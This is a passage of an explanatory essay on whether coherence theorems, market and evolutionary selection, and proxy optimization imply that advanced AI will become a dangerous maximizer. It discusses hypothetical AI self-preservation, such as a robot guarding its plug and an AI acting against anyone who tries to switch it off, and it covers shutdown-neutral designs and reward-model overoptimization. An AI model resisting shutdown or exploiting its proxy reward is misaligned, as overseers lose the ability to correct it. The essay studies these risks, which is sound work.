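- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and refuse the gamble when Z is likely enough.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent would rather visit Rome than Paris, and Paris than stay at home. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that some gamble between Rome and home is exactly as good as Paris. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of Rome, Paris has a utility of 0.7. The agent therefore prefers an even chance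 of Rome or Paris, worth 0.85, to an 80 percent chance of Rome and a 20 percent chance of home, worth 0.8.

Utility here summarizes the agent's preferences. If there are ten possible outcomes, ten numbers determine the agent's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The agent need not store those numbers or calculate anything. Bales distinguishes the claim that an advanced AI would contain a utility function and use it to make decisions from the weaker claim that it would act as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim, which is enough to predict the agent's behaviour if one knows the utility function.

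The axioms also don't restrict what counts as an outcome or which outcomes the agent prefers. Rohin Shah, who accepts that very capable agents will look coherent, asks people to imagine a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. Such an AI would presumably be no safer than one that faced uncertainty. But the theorem would then require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be strange if that alone made an AI try to take over the world.

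### A robot that only twitches

Shah's main argument is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, provided that the function can depend on the whole history of what has happened. Take a complete description of what an agent would do in every situation, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent maximizes expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to what it actually does at each step and less to anything else. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility under such a function. It is hard to see how anyone could exploit the robot, since it doesn't seem to want anything.

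A coherent robot that values only twitching may or may not be as dangerous as one that maximizes paperclips, depending on its utility function. If its utility is the total number of twitches it ever makes, a capable robot will stop twitching long enough to repair its motors, collect spare batteries and guard its plug. But suppose that a twitch now is worth 1, a twitch at the next moment 1/3, a twitch at the moment after that 1/9, and so on. All the later twitches together are then worth at most 1/2, so the robot never gives up a twitch now for any number of later ones, and it keeps twitching even while a technician reaches for the plug.

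Shah allows that the harmless robot could even be intelligent, in the sense that it has an accurate model of the world, though the model would have no effect on what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about what people want from machines and does not follow from the theorem.

Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays to trade in a circle. Its preferences are coherent if, at the moment of each trade, it most wants the thing it is trading for. We therefore can't predict anything about what an AI would do from knowing only that it would act as if it maximized expected utility.

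Letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment would make the agent that takes taxis from Berkeley back to Berkeley incoherent again, because it ends up in the same place with less money. But Richard Ngo found that this remedy also rules out sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, and there may be no single moment that contains enough evidence to show whether that has happened. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song will not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

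The remedy also excludes less than it seems to. A traveller who returns to Berkeley is older and has new memories, so the world is never in exactly the same state twice. An observer usually doesn't know what an agent believes either, and strange enough beliefs can make almost any action look like the best one. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, because its vagueness is at least obvious.

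### Which utility functions are likely

Defenders of the argument can agree that functions like U exist and still consider them irrelevant. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object perfectly maximizes some utility function, but argues that if modelling something as a maximizer is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to the person using the model. Describing a chess program as trying to win is useful because it helps people predict the result of a game without knowing the program's moves. Describing the robot as a maximizer of U doesn't help them predict its behaviour, because they would already need to know what the robot will do to write down U.

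Limited memory rules out many strange utility functions. If an agent receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible series of 300 observations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real agent could store a separate, arbitrary response to each one, so real agents have to follow shorter rules. Many short rules that produce useful behaviour involve pursuing a goal. But "always twitch" is also a very short rule, so limited memory doesn't rule out the twitching robot.

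Nobody wants the robot, which rules it out. Companies train AI systems to get results, and the people and processes that shape a system ignore most differences between histories. Defenders of the claim that optimization produces coherent agents can therefore count two histories as the same outcome unless some trainer, customer or competitor would treat them differently. On this view the taxi rides are wasteful, because the people paying for them care about the $150 and not about travelling in a circle. The claim then has content, but that content depends on facts about what people reward.

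Bales likewise holds that useful predictions require some limits on an AI's possible utility functions and beliefs. Research on present training methods might reveal these limits, as might the idea that simple functions are easier to compute. Such limits could bring the danger back if they favoured functions like the chess robot's, which counts games won anywhere and at any time, with no maximum. Bales wonders whether knowing this much about an AI's goals would be more informative than the expected utility model itself.

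The people who train an AI may also care how it gets its results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that utility can depend on an agent's actions as well as on the state of the world, and holds that such agents can in theory be arbitrarily competitive. For example, two trading programs might both value profit, but one also treats every lie it tells a client as a loss of $1 billion. They can make the same trades whenever honesty is most profitable. The honest program will earn less if lying is often profitable and goes unpunished, but it is no less coherent. As with the twitches, its safety depends on how its utility function handles time. If its utility depends on the total number of lies it will ever tell, it might go to great lengths now to avoid lying later.

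### Options an agent cannot rank

All of these agents satisfy the four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid losses without satisfying them. Writers on AI had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the theorems they cited and finds none that proves this claim.

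The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems are about series of bets that guarantee an agent a loss, but they restrict only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

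An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to decide, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, which is better than the egg alone.

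A money pump argument for completeness is meant to show that this gap can lead to a loss. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a $1 charge, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and someone offers it B in exchange. The agent may accept, because it does not prefer A to B. It may then exchange B for A−, because it does not prefer B to A− either. It would then have A− when it could have kept A.

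But the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley suggests that it could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. Since it never preferred A− to B, it loses nothing by refusing.

Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X in order to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out Y when the agent prefers Y to Z. But the policy rules out Y only if Y is worse than X, in which case Z is also worse than X by transitivity. An agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would have kept X.

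Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for all the axioms except continuity, objects that options an agent can no longer reach should not affect what it is rational to choose. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both face a choice between B and A−, but one gave up A earlier and the other never had it. Under Thornley's policy, the first has to keep B while the second may take either. Gustafsson thinks this difference is irrational, since both agents have the same possible futures.

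Thornley can reply that the argument about AI concerns what advanced agents will do, which need not be what philosophers consider rational. The policy protects an agent from a loss without requiring it to change its preferences. The agent has to remember what it turned down, which is easy for a computer. The dispute also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

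Agents with preferential gaps face a difficulty when they gamble. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. It seems obvious that the agent should take the left box, since both boxes offer an even chance of the egg or the album and only the left has the extra dollar. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the left box holds one treasure and a dollar, the right box holds the other treasure, and the agent has no preference between them. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer the left box in cases like this. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about incomplete preferences and uncertainty, and asks whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete.

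### Whether the gaps would last

An agent that can safely keep its preferential gaps might still do better without them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for this in *Why Not Subagents?*, using two people who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. The numbers are their utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
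| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore miss chances to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which would benefit them both.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a randomized contract. Suppose the pair expect 10 chances to exchange mushroom for anchovy and 20 chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the first kind of exchange, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his veto on the second. On average they will make 10 exchanges of each kind, leaving them with 10 pepperoni pizzas in place of 10 mushroom and as much anchovy as before. John loses 1 on each exchange of the first kind and gains 2 on each of the second, for an average gain of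 10. David gains 2 on each of the first kind and loses 1 on each of the second, so his average gain is also 10.

The contract moves the pair toward a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of maximizers has an incentive to become a single maximizer, and an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They present this as an intuitive argument with gaps. For example, John and David consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. And if they disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no contract that appealed to both.

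The argument also depends on the veto on trades between toppings the agent can't rank. An agent willing to make those trades could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without any contract, and Thornley's policy would then prevent it from going back to mushroom. It could get the same benefit while its preferences remained incomplete.

Sami Petersen develops this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, an agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan and then follows any of the rest, without later switching to something worse than what it could have had. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen.

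The remaining worry is that after enough choices, such an agent will behave as though its preferences were complete. This can happen to some extent when the agent meets options that it had not imagined. Suppose it gives up A for B, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it A−. It has to refuse, as if it preferred B to A−. But Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then its choice will always be arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. An agent that can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums will always be free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

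Petersen and Wentworth disagree about what follows from Petersen's example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. Petersen says this does not show that the mule prefers hay, because it could just as well have chosen the water and might do so next time. Wentworth answers that, with an off switch, the AI's behaviour after the choice is what matters. If an AI arbitrarily picks a plan in which it stays on, it might then act against anyone who tries to switch it off.

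Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps between being shut down at one time and at another, so that they would not give anything up to change the time of shutdown. Petersen replied to Wentworth that this proposal includes further conditions to stop an AI from interfering with the switch. If so, preferential gaps alone do not make an agent safe, even though they mean it is not a maximizer.

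### One limit or several endpoints

Bales expects optimization to push AI systems only part of the way toward coherence, so optimization could stop at agents that still violate some of the axioms. An AI that promoted wellbeing and counted infinite suffering as infinitely bad, for example, would violate continuity. A swindler who demanded £100 to prevent such suffering might still not get the money, because the AI would consider whether paying a probable liar was the best use of £100. Economists and philosophers have mathematical models of agents without continuity, and even of agents with neither continuity nor completeness. These models allow more kinds of behaviour, so they are less useful for prediction.

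Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness and suspects that the money pump succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. Behaviour can be a poor guide to whether an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly better version of B. If the first two trades show indifference between A and B, the agent should accept the improved B, so its refusal suggests a preferential gap. But a maximizer that wanted A all along and took a roundabout route to it would make the same choices. To tell the two apart, people would need to see how the agent responds to other offers or understand how it works inside.

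The pressure to avoid losses does not lead to a single kind of agent. It can eliminate agents that pay to go in circles, but it does not favor any one of a paperclip maximizer, a robot that cares mainly about its next movement, an honest trading program, and an agent that keeps its preferential gaps and remembers what it has turned down. A defender of the limiting-case argument can answer that other pressures will favor some of these agents over others. For instance, if companies reward AI systems for results over long periods, the systems that survive may well be those with ambitious, open-ended goals. That would be a reason to expect danger, but it would come from what companies reward rather than from the pressure to avoid losses, and different rewards could lead to a different kind of agent.

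Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI at once, including expected utility theory, game theory, informal ideas about goals, and a cognitive science theory that treats the mind as a prediction machine. The perfect maximizer is then more like the liquid-drop model of the nucleus, which physicists use for some questions and not for others, than like the frictionless plane.

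## What selection does in markets and in evolution

Economists and biologists have long argued that selection makes firms and organisms behave as if they were maximizing something, whether or not they are trying to. The convergence premise is a similar claim about AI systems. In both economics and biology, researchers found that selection leads to maximizing behaviour only under certain conditions, and that the quantity maximized may not be the one people expected.

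### Firms that act as if they maximize profit

Economics textbooks assume that firms maximize profit, but few managers do the calculations this would require. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could still make predictions. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the travellers planned ahead. Similarly, firms that make money stay in business, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

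Alchian argued that a firm can survive without maximizing profit, because it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Trial and error may also stop short of the best policy. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down first. A firm can even survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example in which a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

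Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that firms act as if they were maximizing their expected returns, because a firm that didn't come close would probably not last. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the relevant formulas and could solve them instantly. Nobody thinks he does, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same results. *A Tale of Two Classics* finds this reasoning sound as far as it goes, since biologists also separate the reason a trait exists from the mechanism that produces it. Sunflowers turn toward the sun because selection favoured plants that did, but the mechanism that turns them need not resemble that reason.

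Friedman also held that a theory must specify where it works and how large its errors are. A heavy ball dropped from a roof falls almost as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not. Physicists meet much the same requirement when they use the frictionless plane. The claim that firms fail if they don't maximize does not meet it, because it doesn't specify in which markets firms behave almost as if they were maximizers.

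The economist Sidney Winter tried to find out in a dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls building simple models of an industry under selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes this work as an attempt to identify when selection would favour maximizers.

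In a model by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson, discussed in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), prices never change and every firm has access to the same technology. One way of running a firm is then always the most profitable, and the firms that use it reinvest their earnings and take over. If prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable method can change as the firms using it grow. For example, a method that needs a lot of copper may be the best one until the firms using it drive up the price of copper. Blume and Easley showed that such a market may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

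Selection can also be slow or noisy. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which competition takes a very long time to reach a steady state, and weak strategies survive because they became established early. In another model, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme. The best performers are then increasingly likely to be lucky rather than skilled, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

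### A bet that selection favours

Even when selection works quickly and well, it may not favour agents that maximize expected profit. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that has a 60 percent chance of landing the right way up, and a winning bet pays the amount staked. If the gambler stakes a share f of their wealth each time, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, their wealth grows at an average rate of

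g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate is highest when f is 0.2. Economists call the policy of betting for the fastest growth the Kelly rule.

| Share of wealth staked | Change in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | +20% | Ruin at the first loss |

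Staking everything each round maximizes the gambler's expected wealth, which after ten rounds is 6.2 times the starting amount. But out of a thousand people who bet this way, about six would have 1,024 times their starting money after ten rounds, and the rest would have nothing. With more rounds, ruin becomes almost certain. If all thousand staked 20 percent each round instead, they would all still have money to bet after ten rounds.

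Every gambler in the table could be coherent. A gambler should stake everything if their utility equals their wealth, 20 percent if it is the logarithm of their wealth, and about 10 percent if it is −1 divided by their wealth. Selection favours gamblers who always stake 20 percent, even if they do so out of superstition, so it favours a particular way of betting rather than maximization in general.

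An intelligent maximizer to which every dollar was worth the same would knowingly accept near-certain ruin for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A paperclip maximizer would bet this way if each dollar bought the same number of paperclips. A defender of the convergence premise therefore can't assume that an intelligent maximizer would bet less because it foresaw ruin.

Firms can face a similar choice. Blume and Easley cite a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve. A long enough run of losses will eventually use up the reserve, so such firms are not the most likely to survive.

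### Which traders survive

In financial markets the odds are not fixed, because prices depend on what everyone buys. Blume and Easley (1992) found that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, the market still favours those who invest as if they had accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, interpret this as selection for an attitude to risk rather than for rationality. A rational trader with accurate beliefs can lose everything because of a different attitude to risk, and a trader with false beliefs can survive if the mistakes happen to lead to investments similar to those the market favours.

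A trader's attitude to risk no longer affects survival if traders also choose how much to save and markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that survival then depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how much the trader values the future compared with the present.

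Suppose it rains on 60 percent of days. Two traders start equally rich, have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, but one knows the true chance of rain and the other thinks it is 50 percent. Each splits their bets between wet and dry weather in proportion to how likely they think each is. A wet day multiplies the ratio of the better forecaster's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The ratio grows by about 2 percent a day, as in the coin bet, so after a typical year the better forecaster is about 1,550 times richer. But if the better forecaster were less patient, and spent 4 percent of their wealth each day while the other spent 1 percent, the worse forecaster would end up with nearly all the wealth.

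The best support for the convergence premise from markets is that, with enough opportunities to trade, selection leaves only agents whose beliefs are accurate or whose greater patience makes up for their mistakes. Selection for patience is also relevant to the danger premise, since an agent that cares about the distant future has more reason to protect itself and gather resources. But every trader in these market models maximizes expected utility from the start, so the results are about which maximizers survive and don't show that selection turns other agents into maximizers.

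The result can fail if markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. The best response for the rational traders is to spend more now and save less, which eventually leaves them with nothing.

Coury and Sciubba show that traders with false beliefs can survive in a large class of incomplete markets. Suppose the only asset pays the same amount in rain and in snow, and a trader's other income is also the same in both. If the trader is right about the combined chance of rain and snow but badly wrong about which is more likely, they will buy what they would have bought with correct beliefs. Nobody can profit from the mistake, because there is no way to bet on rain against snow. Coury and Sciubba also construct cases in which a trader with false beliefs survives and changes prices despite being less patient than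 a trader with correct beliefs.

What succeeds can also depend on how rational everyone else is. *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) describes a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all guess zero. But if the average is 30, a guess of 20 beats a guess of zero. Rational players amplify the effect of a few irrational ones in games like this, where people gain by doing what others do, but tend to cancel it out in games where people gain by doing the opposite, such as entering a market that others are avoiding.

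### Organisms as maximizers

Biologists who study animal behaviour often use optimality models. They list the options open to an animal, calculate which would contribute most to its survival and reproduction, and predict that the animal will choose it. Suppose a beetle gives a bird 6 calories and takes one minute to eat, while a snail gives it 10 calories and takes five minutes to crack and eat. If the bird needs one minute to find each beetle, it gets 3 calories a minute from beetles and should ignore snails, which yield only 2 a minute even after it has found them. If it needs four minutes, it gets only 1.2 calories a minute from beetles and should eat any snail it comes across. A biologist can test this prediction by making beetles scarcer.

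In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the assumption that every trait is optimal for something. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Any dome on rounded arches has such spaces, though the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. A trait may likewise be a by-product of other traits, a result of how bodies grow, or an accident. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists looked for another. The same worry applies to the claim that AI systems maximize utility, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

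Genetics can also keep a population away from the best option. People inherit two copies of each gene. In places with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects its carrier, but two copies cause a severe anaemia. Suppose the fitness of people with no copies is 0.9, with one copy 1, and with two copies 0.2. When the variant is rare, almost everyone who has it has one copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more children inherit two copies. If people mate at random, the variant stops spreading when it makes up a share q of all copies of the gene, where

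q = (1 − 0.9) / [(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.2)] = 1/9

At that point 79.0 percent of people have no copies of the variant, 19.8 percent have one, and 1.2 percent have two. The average fitness is 0.790 × 0.9 + 0.198 × 1 + 0.012 × 0.2, or about 0.91. This is the highest average that any mixture of the two versions can sustain under random mating, but four-fifths of the population do not have the best genotype.

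Selection could not keep everyone at the best genotype even if they all started there. When two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children have no copies, half have one and a quarter have two. The population's average fitness would therefore fall from 1 to 0.775 in one generation.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the idea that organisms are maximizing agents a firm mathematical basis by connecting equations for genetic change to the ones economists use for rational choice. He proved that every organism is doing the best it can if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available alternative that selection would favour. The proof assumes that there are no mutations and that all organisms face the same problems. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch objects that meeting Grafen's condition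 is not the same as being stable. The population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell variant meets the condition but immediately changes, while the population with an average fitness of 0.91 is stable but does not meet it.

Another attempt starts from a theorem, published by Ronald Fisher in 1930, that seems to imply selection can never lower a population's average fitness. On the modern reading, the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness, the part calculated as if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested that this part is the effect of selection in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that if a gene's effect on fitness depends on other genes, selection changes this environment whenever it acts. Okasha later argued, in *Agents and Goals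 in Evolution* (2018), that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits have evolved to serve a single overall goal.

Selection can lower average fitness when an organism's success depends on what others are doing. Suppose a short tree with short neighbours leaves 10 offspring. A tall tree among short ones takes their light and leaves 12, while a short tree among tall ones leaves 5. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light and each has a large trunk to maintain, so each leaves 8. Selection has reduced the average from 10 to 8, even though each tree leaves more offspring than a short tree would in its place.

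### What lets selection reach an optimum

Birch thinks it may be a mistake to look for a general law that selection maximizes fitness. Biologists could instead find principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Several of these conditions matter for firms as well as organisms.

| Selection can reach an optimum if | It may fail if |
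|---|---|
| The best option appears among those competing | No firm tries it, or no combination of genes produces it |
| Successful variants pass on what made them successful | The success was luck, or parents' genes separate in their offspring |
| Each step toward the optimum is an improvement | Things have to get worse before they get better |
| The best option is still the best once it is common | Its spread changes prices or rivals' behaviour |
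| Conditions stay the same for long enough | They change before selection has finished |

Some of these obstacles can disappear over time. Birch discusses Peter Hammerstein's comparison of an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. A mutation that protected people from malaria without causing anaemia could spread through the whole population, which would then no longer be stuck at 0.91. A defender of the convergence premise could likewise argue that an AI system's remaining flaws are temporary. But a population reaches its final stop only if the right mutations occur and the environment stays the same until they have spread, and Birch notes that neither condition can be established from theory alone.

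Even when selection succeeds, the outcome depends on what it rewards. *Evolution & Freedom* points out that a market supplies whatever people demand, and says there is no special reason why a future shaped by intelligent beings should end up maximizing money.

Bhui and colleagues compare markets and evolution with learning, including by machines. Learning works well when feedback is prompt, complete and unbiased. But a person or machine that stops trying an option after early bad results can settle on a false belief about it and never discover the mistake. AIXI kept a false belief in this way when it avoided pressing a button that it wrongly predicted would end all reward.

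## What happens as a proxy is optimized harder

Selection produces whatever it rewards, and people usually have to reward a proxy for what they want. Applied to proxies, the continuity premise implies that if perfect optimization would end terribly, strong but imperfect optimization should already be making results worse. Alternatively, results might stay good until the optimization pressure exceeds what any real system could apply.

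### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Citation counts, for example, are a fair guide to which scientists do good work until universities start using them to decide whom to hire.

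The regressional form of Goodhart's law is a mild failure. A university that hires the most-cited applicants will hire a few who were merely lucky, so its new staff will be less good than their citation counts suggest. They will still be better than average, and being more selective will still help. In the extremal form, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in the unusual cases that optimization selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a model that grades answers. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, it may give its highest grades to answers that are far too long.

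### Slightly wrong goals

Extremal Goodhart is the basis of an argument that a slightly wrong goal could be as bad as a completely wrong one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets it out without endorsing it. An AI's utility function might be close to the true one and agree well with it about familiar situations. But a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of possible futures, where the two functions may be almost unrelated. If they are, the future that scores highest on the AI's function is no better, by the true one, than a future picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing that anyone values. In one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples, the AI's goal includes everything people care about except avoiding boredom, and the result is a single ideal experience repeated forever.

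Carlsmith notes that somebody still has to explain when and why the two functions stop agreeing. Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small change. The argument may also prove too much, since people's values differ from one another. Two people who want to fill the universe with happiness, but define it slightly differently, would each have to regard the other's ideal future as worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would in fact be much better than one full of paperclips.

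How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy harder depends on what kind of mistake the proxy contains. If someone wants a room at 20 degrees and the thermostat aims for 20.5, perfect control leaves them almost as comfortable as they could be. Leaving out something they care about can be much worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Each is represented by a number, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

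Suppose that revenue and engagement quality, which the system is scored on, start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention evenly toward revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Most of the harm in this example comes near the extreme. The owners are worse off than at the start only after the proxy passes 96 percent of its maximum, and the last 1 percent of improvement in the proxy lowers the total from 16 to 14.1.

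Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system reaches a stable state, everything the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. How bad that is depends on how low the value can go. They also prove that, whatever the proxy includes, the loss can exceed any amount if the proxy omits something that can fall far enough. The second result requires that gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses. For example, if two goods always trade one for one and utility is their sum, the owner is as well off with −1,000 of one and 1,010 of the other as with 5 of each. Both results also assume that the goods compete for shared resources and that the proxy never changes. The owner can do better by revising it along the way.

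*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple case that a goal can also go badly wrong by treating a means as an end. A robot might need a rare tool to finish a job worth 100 points, use up the tool in doing so, and take about 100 days to find another. Finishing jobs would then earn it about 1 point a day. If its designers value everything else correctly but also award 5 points for each day it holds a tool, the robot does best by keeping the first tool it finds and never finishing a job.

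### Curves that researchers have measured

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer, as a proxy for their judgment. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when developers optimize a proxy too hard. Asking people to judge every answer was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

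They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, they measured how far its answers had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the optimized one always gives the first, the divergence is 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in the gold score follows

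R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α reflects how quickly true quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these gains:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
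| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10, after which the answers are worse than with no optimization. A model slightly past the peak is slightly worse than one at the peak, with no sudden jump of the kind found in singular limits. The continuity premise predicts this pattern, though the decline here is in the quality of answers.

The far end of the curve can be very hard to reach. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers to get to d = 5 and about 10⁴⁴ to get to d = 10. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point. With a weaker proxy, β is larger and the decline starts sooner. Researchers have to fit the coefficients separately for each method, but under the reinforcement learning formula the gain always falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n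 sampling.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model had less to gain from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, so in this setting a more capable model did not exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. However, neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

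*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

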